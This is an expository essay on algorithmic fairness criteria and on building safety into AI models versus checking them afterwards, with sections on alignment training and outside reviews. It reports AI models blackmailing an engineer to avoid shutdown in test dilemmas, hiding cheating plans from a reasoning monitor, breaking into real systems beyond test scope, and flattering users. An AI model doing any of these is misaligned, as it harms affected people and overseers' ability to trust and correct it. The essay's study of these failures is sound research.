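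The identity also shows how a mistake in ProPublica's data affected its figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a wrongly applied cutoff date had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each compares only people with the same outcome. But at the lower base rate, the same error rates imply a PPV of about 52 percent for all defendants, not the 61 percent ProPublica reported. The mistake therefore made a flag look more accurate than it was, but it probably had little effect on the comparison between groups. If it inflated the odds of rearrest in the same proportion for both, the corrected PPVs would be about 54 percent for Black defendants and 50 percent for white defendants, still 4 points apart.

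Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Instead of equal error rates, they require both groups to have the same average score, x, among people who have the outcome, and the same average score, y, among people who don't. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Two different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

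The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, a lender can meet all three by giving every applicant the same score, but the score then doesn't help the lender choose among them. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves further conflicts between criteria that compare how much different groups benefit from a programme.

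### Approximate fairness

Allowing small differences in the PPV and the false negative rate can narrow the gap in false positive rates. In the example above, suppose each may differ by 5 percentage points between the groups. If the first group has a PPV of 62.5 percent and a false negative rate of 37.5 percent, and the second has 57.5 and 32.5 percent, the false positive rates are 37.5 and 33.3 percent. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 4. Better prediction also narrows the gap. If the PPV is 90 percent and the false negative rate 10 percent in both groups, the false positive rates are 10 and 7 percent.

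Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, but they did not work out how close is enough in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people, such as loan default by sex. In 29 of them, they found a way to select people that made both error rates and the PPV nearly equal across groups without lowering the overall PPV. One of the three exceptions was a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome rate was 27 percent in rural areas and 9 percent in towns.

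However, the researchers made these selections knowing the true outcomes. They showed that a fair selection exists, but left open whether a model could find it using only what is known in advance.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested predictive models in four public programmes. In Johnson County, Kansas, officials could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. Among people who did return, the best models had selected white people 40 to 100 percent more often than Black people. Setting a separate threshold for each group made these rates nearly equal. In this programme and the other three, on school dropout, housing inspections and classroom funding, such adjustments changed the share of correct selections by less than 1 percentage point.

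Accuracy fell only slightly, partly because changing a threshold affects only people near it. If a programme moves 20 of its 500 places from people with a 50 percent risk to people with a 45 percent risk, it loses one correct selection on average, which lowers the share of correct selections by 0.2 percentage points. But Rodolfa and colleagues studied only programmes that ration help, and they equalised only one error rate, so their result doesn't show that conflicting criteria can be met together.

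### Changing the data

Developers can change the training data so that a model has less group difference to learn. In reweighting, a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed, each example gets the weight

P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

which makes group and outcome statistically independent in the weighted data. Suppose two groups of equal size have default rates of 15 and 23 percent. Defaulters in the first group get a weight of 1.27 and those in the second 0.83, so both groups appear to default at 19 percent.

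Reweighting works with any learning method that accepts weights, and it needs group labels only for the training data. But the model learns from default rates that aren't real, which harms calibration, and it can still infer group membership from other inputs. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) tested reweighting on four data sets and found that the models often still had substantial group gaps. Collecting more examples or better inputs for a group that the model predicts poorly is slower and more expensive, but it can reduce that group's errors without making predictions worse for anyone else.

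### Changing the objective

Agarwal and colleagues instead put the criterion into training as a constraint. For equal selection rates, they look for the most accurate model that satisfies

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a

where ε is the largest gap the developers will accept. The method trains a series of models. If those trained so far flag too many people in one group, the next round puts a higher price on flagging members of that group. The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

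This collection provably comes close to the lowest error that the constraint allows. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, since a group with a hundredth as many examples has a margin of error about ten times as wide. The method needs group labels in training but not when the model is in use, which matters where lenders are not allowed to consider race. It can't enforce calibration or predictive parity. Because the choice of model is random, two identical applicants can get different decisions. Developers can avoid this by choosing a single model if they accept a slightly worse result.

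### Changing the thresholds

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set score cutoffs separately for each group without changing the model. Their first criterion, equalized odds, requires equal error rates across groups. The weaker one, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. One cutoff per group is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds may need two, with a lottery for applicants whose scores fall between them.

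They calculated how much profit each fairness rule would cost a hypothetical lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The lender breaks even when 18 percent of borrowers default. With a single cutoff for everyone, it earns 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white applicants who would repay. Equal opportunity yields 92.8 percent of the maximum, equalized odds 80.2 percent and equal selection rates 69.8 percent. Equalized odds is expensive because the lender has to predict as poorly for every group as it does for the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. These losses are much larger than those in Rodolfa and colleagues' programmes, so we can't assume that fairness is nearly free in lending.

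Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in equal opportunity because a lender that predicts poorly for a small group bears the cost itself, which gives it a reason to collect better information. A drawback is that the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) adds that lotteries make the chance of approval jump at each cutoff, and that applicants with the same score can have different chances depending on their group.

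Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six data sets and found that this simple adjustment matched or beat every other method they tested at every level of equality in error rates. They took the most accurate model for each task, regardless of its error gaps, and adjusted its thresholds. Many researchers had assumed that methods applied during training would do better. One such method, the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues, took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

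Agarwal and colleagues had found that their method sometimes did better than adjusting thresholds. Cruz and Hardt attribute such findings to unequal comparisons, in which one method started from a more accurate model or had to meet the criterion less exactly. Theory also supports Cruz and Hardt's result, because Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a score is close to the best possible prediction, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way of equalising error rates. Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the developer can use group membership when making decisions, and the experiments covered only tables of data, not images or text.

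### Biased labels and changing conditions

All three kinds of intervention can fail if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two groups commit an offence, but the police arrest three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded offence rates are then 30 and 20 percent. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would have equal error rates and perfect calibration, but would flag one group 1.5 times as often for the same behaviour. Lenders have a related problem, because they learn whether applicants repay only for the loans they approve. Equal selection rates don't depend on recorded outcomes, but enforcing them would hide real differences in behaviour between groups as well as correct false ones.

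Statistics alone can't always show which situation a developer is in. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution. In one, the best score uses a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but no test based only on those three variables can distinguish them.

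Which fairness criterion fails under distribution shift depends on what changes. Suppose two groups both default at a rate of 20 percent, and a model has a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent in each. If one group's default rate rises to 30 percent but its defaulters and repayers still get the same scores as before, the error rates stay equal. But the PPV rises from 35 to 48 percent in that group alone, and the scores are no longer calibrated. If instead different people apply and the same facts about an applicant still imply the same risk, an accurate score can stay calibrated while the error rates of the two groups become unequal.

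Rodolfa and colleagues checked for such drift by setting thresholds on data from one period and applying them to a later one. In Kansas, the thresholds still selected nearly equal shares of the Black and white people who returned to jail. The results for Hispanic people, about 11 percent of the population studied, varied much more.

### Searching among equally good models

Developers can also look for a fairer model among equally accurate ones. In US discrimination law, a less discriminatory alternative is a policy that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups. To find one, a lender can train many models with different random seeds, inputs and settings, discard the noticeably less accurate ones, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. The lender needs group labels to compare the models, but not to make individual decisions.

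The more accurate a model is, the less it can shrink the gap between groups in the share of people it flags. In any group, the share flagged can differ from the share who default by at most the model's error rate in that group. If 15 percent of one group and 23 percent of the other default, a model that misclassifies 2 percent of each group must flag them at rates at least 4 points apart. With error rates of 4 percent or more, the flag rates can be equal. Most loan models make more errors than that, so in principle they could narrow the gap.

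An ordinary search may still not find it. In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues tried a wide range of models, and all had large gaps before the researchers adjusted the thresholds. A search can also appear to succeed by luck. Suppose the lender tests 100 models, each on a different sample of 1,000 people per group. If every model flags about half the people and has a true gap of 6 points, the smallest measured gap will typically be close to zero. Testing every model on the same people reduces this effect, but the lender still needs fresh data to confirm the chosen model's gap.

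Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2024 that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model can't work, and that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness. One open question is how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model. Also in 2024, the US lender Upstart and the law firm monitoring its model ended their review without agreeing whether a fairer alternative performed well enough to adopt.

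### Why language models fit these criteria badly

A loan model makes one kind of decision about a definite population. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the usual fairness criteria are hard even to apply to general-purpose language models, because drafting emails, answering medical questions and writing code share no single outcome Y, and there is no fixed group of people across which to compare error rates. They also cite a 2021 proof that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on.

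Developers cannot simply hide group membership either, because text contains many clues to it. Language models can infer people's age, location and gender from their posts on the forum Reddit. Removing the clues can also damage the meaning. If a story says that Alice had an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting her origin removes the reason. Information that should play no part in a loan decision, such as pregnancy, may be essential in medicine.

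A system made of fair parts can still be unfair. Suppose two models each approve half the applicants in each of two groups, and an employer hires only people approved by both. If the models approve the same people in one group but their approvals are unrelated in the other, the employer hires 50 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second.

Anthis and colleagues make a conceptual argument, not a mathematical proof, despite the word "impossibility" in their title. They accept that new fairness criteria might avoid the problem, and they recommend testing models in specific uses. When an employer uses a language model only to screen applications for one job, the ordinary criteria apply.

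### Audits of hiring and medical advice

Most audits of language models change a person's name or stated background and leave everything else the same. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

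David Rozado asked 22 models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. Over 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time. They picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time, so order affected their choices more than gender did.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that measured bias depends on how realistic the test is. Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias in plain prompts. But when the researchers added details such as a company's name, its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. They then kept the gaps below 2.5 points by identifying and neutralising the directions in the models' internal signals that corresponded to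 race and gender. This method requires access to a model's internals, which most employers don't have.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income.

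The hiring studies disagree about Black candidates, which suggests that no single audit can establish the direction of a model's bias. All four studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. They measure whether changing a detail changes the output, which is different from comparing error rates between real groups. A model that ignored names could still make more mistakes about real applicants from one group, because their careers or writing styles differ from those most common in its training data.

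### Which criterion should prevail

The theorems show which criteria conflict, but not which to prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend any, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

The argument for calibration is that a given score should correspond to the same risk in every group. If a score of 30 percent corresponds to a real risk of 20 percent in one group and 40 percent in another, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. But a lender could still use calibrated scores to discriminate deliberately. If it ignored applicants' incomes and gave everyone the average default rate of their neighbourhood, its scores would be calibrated, and it could use them to reject reliable borrowers in poor areas.

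Equal error rates protect people who have done nothing to deserve a bad decision. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives everyone flagged as high-risk a longer sentence. If the rule adds 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. Critics reply that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group. If more of its members are close to the cutoff, the group will have more errors even when the model estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies the same cutoff to all. Equalizing the error rates would then require treating people with the same risk differently.

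Equal selection rates are most attractive when people distrust the recorded outcomes or think that past injustice caused them to differ between groups. But the criterion allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and at random in another, and it rules out even a perfect model if the groups' base rates differ. It can also harm the people it is meant to help, since a borrower who defaults on a loan ends up with a worse credit record.

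The effect of a decision on people can narrow the choice of fairness criterion. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a programme offering help should be most concerned about people it wrongly passes over, and a court deciding on bail about people it wrongly detains. On this view, the same rearrest score could need different criteria when a county uses it to offer mental health care and when a judge uses it to keep someone in jail.

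## Building properties in or checking them afterwards

The claim that developers should build in properties such as fairness and stability rests on several separate arguments, some with much better evidence than others. A lender can correct a finished model by setting a separate threshold for each group, and when the goal was equal error rates, Cruz and Hardt found no training method that did better. Certificates of stability, by contrast, work best for networks that developers trained to be easy to certify. Rudin goes further and would restrict the form of any model used for high-stakes decisions.

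### The cost of late repairs

One argument for building properties in comes from software engineering. Barry Boehm, who collected cost figures from large projects in the 1970s, concluded that fixing a mistake after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it at the design stage. For small projects he put the ratio at about 5. In 2016, however, Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found no consistent sign that faults took more effort to fix when they were found later.

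The work needed to correct an AI model afterwards depends on how much of its training developers have to repeat. Recalibrating a loan model may mean choosing a single number. Repeating the pretraining of a language model can take months. Further training on a small set of examples lies in between, and can take very little computation. Anthropic researchers greatly reduced one kind of misbehaviour with 3 million tokens of extra training text, whereas Steerling-8B, a fairly small language model, was pretrained on 450,000 times as many.

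These comparisons include only the developer's costs. A lender that discovers after two years that its model overcharged women might replace the model in a week, but it would still have to find and repay the borrowers. This is a good reason to deal with such faults before release, though thorough testing could do that as well as better design.

### Which faults developers can repair

A correction applied to a model's output can use only the information in that output. Suppose a loan model gives a group of applicants the same 20 percent risk of default, but half of them have a true risk of 10 percent and the other half 30 percent. The average is right, so recalibration changes nothing, and no other rule based on the score alone can separate the two halves. Late corrections work well for calibration and error rates, which depend on how a lender converts scores into probabilities and decisions,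 but they can't add a distinction that the model never learned.

Developers can also change the weights of a finished network, but the effects are hard to contain. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. Late changes can also be easy to undo. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

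A direct comparison favours building properties in. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and their other abilities didn't suffer. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so later safeguards are still needed.

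### What aviation does about untestable risks

The case for building properties in is strongest where testing can't demonstrate the required level of safety. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of flight.

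Regulators therefore also control how manufacturers develop the software. Under the standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical software must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can be enough to show this. People who didn't write the code must carry out many of the checks.

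These methods don't transfer easily to neural networks. No weight implements a particular requirement, and nobody can write down a complete definition of a pedestrian for a network to satisfy. Measuring code coverage is also of little use, because a typical image classifier runs the same operations on every picture. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed "learning assurance" for machine learning, which extends the controls to the training data. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the data represent them.

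The comparison with aircraft fails in other ways too. Air behaves the same way every year, but chatbot users invent new requests, and some try to make the chatbot misbehave. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months. Also, no one has proved that following DO-178C produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. Confidence in the standard comes largely from its service record, which is a check made afterwards.

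### Checks that become targets

Developers can also ruin a check by training models to pass it. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models have a hidden fault, and a test catches 18 of the 20. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 are faulty, or 2.4 percent. Now suppose developers train the models on cases like those in the test until 18 of the 20 faulty ones pass but still have the fault. Then 18 of the 98 models that pass are faulty, or 18 percent, compared with 20 percent before the test.

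Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed something similar in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and a second model checked its written reasoning for plans to cheat, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the work. When they penalized the first model for writing down such plans, it continued to cheat but often left the plans out of its reasoning.

This problem affects both approaches, though people sometimes use it to argue for building properties in. A fairness penalty in the objective is also a measure that developers optimize, and a model can satisfy it without becoming fair in any wider sense. So developers should keep some checks out of training.

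### How far alignment training carries

Developers try to build good conduct into language models mainly through alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. This training can succeed only if it generalizes, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas. In each one, an AI system can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases. The researchers then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training.

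| Extra training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with choices and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed an AI system declining the unethical option, but they improved the model's behaviour only slightly. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice in the last row was also less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

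The test dilemmas alone would have given a misleading picture of how well the training worked. Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on both. Kutasov and colleagues call training on similar dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

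Training on texts that resemble ordinary pretraining data can also help. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The researchers suspect that a model reverts to patterns from pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and that those patterns include the misbehaving AI systems of science fiction.

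*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended behaviour can determine what it then learns from alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This is another case of underspecification, since the same examples of good behaviour fit more than one set of values.

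Later evidence is less encouraging. Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in every production model from Opus 4.5 until May 2026. That summer the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

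Developers can therefore build in conduct that extends beyond the training examples, but they can't yet predict how far it will extend. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations, and they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. They say that a rate of zero on their dilemmas does not guarantee safety in other situations.

### Guaranteed safe AI

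The most demanding proposal for building safety in would replace such experiments with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, describes an approach with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may show only that harm is very unlikely.

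An insulin pump shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the world model says that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood glucose by 30 to 50 milligrams per decilitre, and the specification says that no dose may bring it below 70. A neural network can propose any dose, but a short program limits it to (G − 70)/50 units, where G is the current level and is at least 70. Even if each unit has its largest effect, the level falls only to

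G − 50 × (G − 70)/50 = 70

The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on how the network works. At a glucose level of 170, for example, the limit is 2 units of insulin. But if exercise has made the patient more sensitive and each unit now lowers glucose by 60, those 2 units bring it down to 50, which is dangerously low. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a world model that was wrong about the patient's sensitivity.

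The same weakness limits probabilistic guarantees. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm in the world model is at most ε, and suppose the model's probability for any event is within d of the real one. The real probability of harm is then at most ε + d. If ε is one in a million and d is 1 percent, the guarantee is only that the probability of harm is at most about 1 percent. Proving a smaller ε would hardly lower this bound, because almost all of it comes from the possible error in the world model.

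In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and that no available model of the physical world is detailed enough to give strong guarantees against the most serious threats. For instance, nobody can predict everything a new molecule will do in the human body. Writing the specification for a general-purpose chatbot is just as difficult, because no one has a mathematical definition of harmful advice.

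Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the range of 30 to 50 does, and that the method can start with narrow tasks. This reply is convincing for insulin pumps and power grids, where engineers already have good equations, but much less so for an assistant that talks to millions of people. AI models have become far better at writing proofs since 2024, so the verifier now looks more achievable, but that progress doesn't establish whether a world model is accurate.

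The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme aimed to combine mathematical modelling tools with AI that could write models and proofs, then try the combination in areas such as energy and health care. ARIA later dropped a planned £18 million grant for the machine-learning part and focused more on the mathematical tools.

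### Why later checks remain necessary

Developers can build in only the properties they think of, and some needs appear only in use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* notes that the problem came to light only through users' reports, despite testing before release. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so benefits from such examples, but OpenAI's own account matches. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It withdrew the update within days and said it would add such tests to its release process.

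Designers also make mistakes, including in the tests themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a set of records containing the fourth case, and Anthropic noticed the omission only while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

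Independence matters because people tend to miss faults in their own work and may have reasons not to look for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft's flight-control software could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The industry's strict development rules didn't prevent this failure. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, before investigators had established its cause, and the US authorities let it fly again only after Boeing had changed the software.

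London's proposal to keep checking medical AI while it is in use rests on similar reasoning. The study of AI agents found that they were inconsistent in ways their accuracy scores did not show.

### What an outside review could establish

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much such a check can achieve. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning conduct that conflicts with their developers' intentions. According to the report, the models probably had no strong abilities that they could conceal, severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

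In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

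The reason for the agreement matters, because a conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability has to be checked again for every new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being seriously misaligned, a 0.1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the controls. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.005 percent. If a more capable successor has a 20 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 percent, even though the alignment training and the controls are no worse.

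Limited access also restricted what the reviewers could establish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither. After reading examples missing from the public version of the report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

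METR had much more access for its next project, on the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the conclusion.

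Outside reviewers can also find plain errors. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was part of the evidence in Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR said it would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported such automation since the model's release.

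However, reviewers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that plans for outside audits of companies' safety claims are premature, because the claims aren't yet precise enough to verify. METR has to judge whether an argument is persuasive, because it has no standard to check against as an aviation inspector does.

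### What EU law requires of designers

The European Union's AI Act requires both design measures and later checks for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles are mainly about design:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.
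- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the design must help them to remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It specifically mentions manipulated training data and adversarial examples.

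Under Article 13, a bank may be able to use a neural network if its loan officers can interpret the scores well enough to use them properly. The article doesn't say that they must be able to follow the computation, so it isn't equivalent to Rudin's rule. Article 14 may be harder to satisfy in practice. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, so giving people more information about a model doesn't prove that their oversight is effective.

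Other articles of the law apply after the design stage and require developers to assess a system before they sell it, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. For credit scoring, though, the developer can carry out the pre-sale assessment without an outside body, so the law doesn't ensure the independence that aviation rules require for critical software.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Legislating for design is difficult without such standards, because a developer can't show that its model has an "appropriate"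 level of robustness until someone has decided how to measure it.

### Designing models that others can check

Some properties are worth building in mainly because they make later checks possible. Certified training keeps the ranges of values inside a network narrow, so a verifier can prove that a label is stable. An additive model lets a doctor find a dangerous asthma term. In the insulin example, the designers put the dose limit in a separate program so that the proof did not have to cover the network. Without such choices, an inspector of the finished system may be able to run only ordinary tests.

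Design depends equally on checks, because developers need to know whether a change in training had the intended effect. Kutasov and colleagues could tell that training on advice worked better than training on practice dilemmas only because they had audits that resembled neither. If Anthropic trained its models on cases from those audits, it would need new audits to find out whether the next method generalizes.

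This creates a conflict within a company, because the team that trains a model would like to use every known failure as a training example, while the team that evaluates it needs some failures that were never used in training. A company can settle this by reserving some test cases in advance and giving them to people outside the training team. Even then, the reserved cases lose some of their value each time the developers learn a result and adjust the training in response.

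Baker and colleagues similarly advised developers not to train models directly to produce written reasoning that looks acceptable, even if this means accepting somewhat worse behaviour for now, because a monitor can catch cheating only while the model still writes its plans down.
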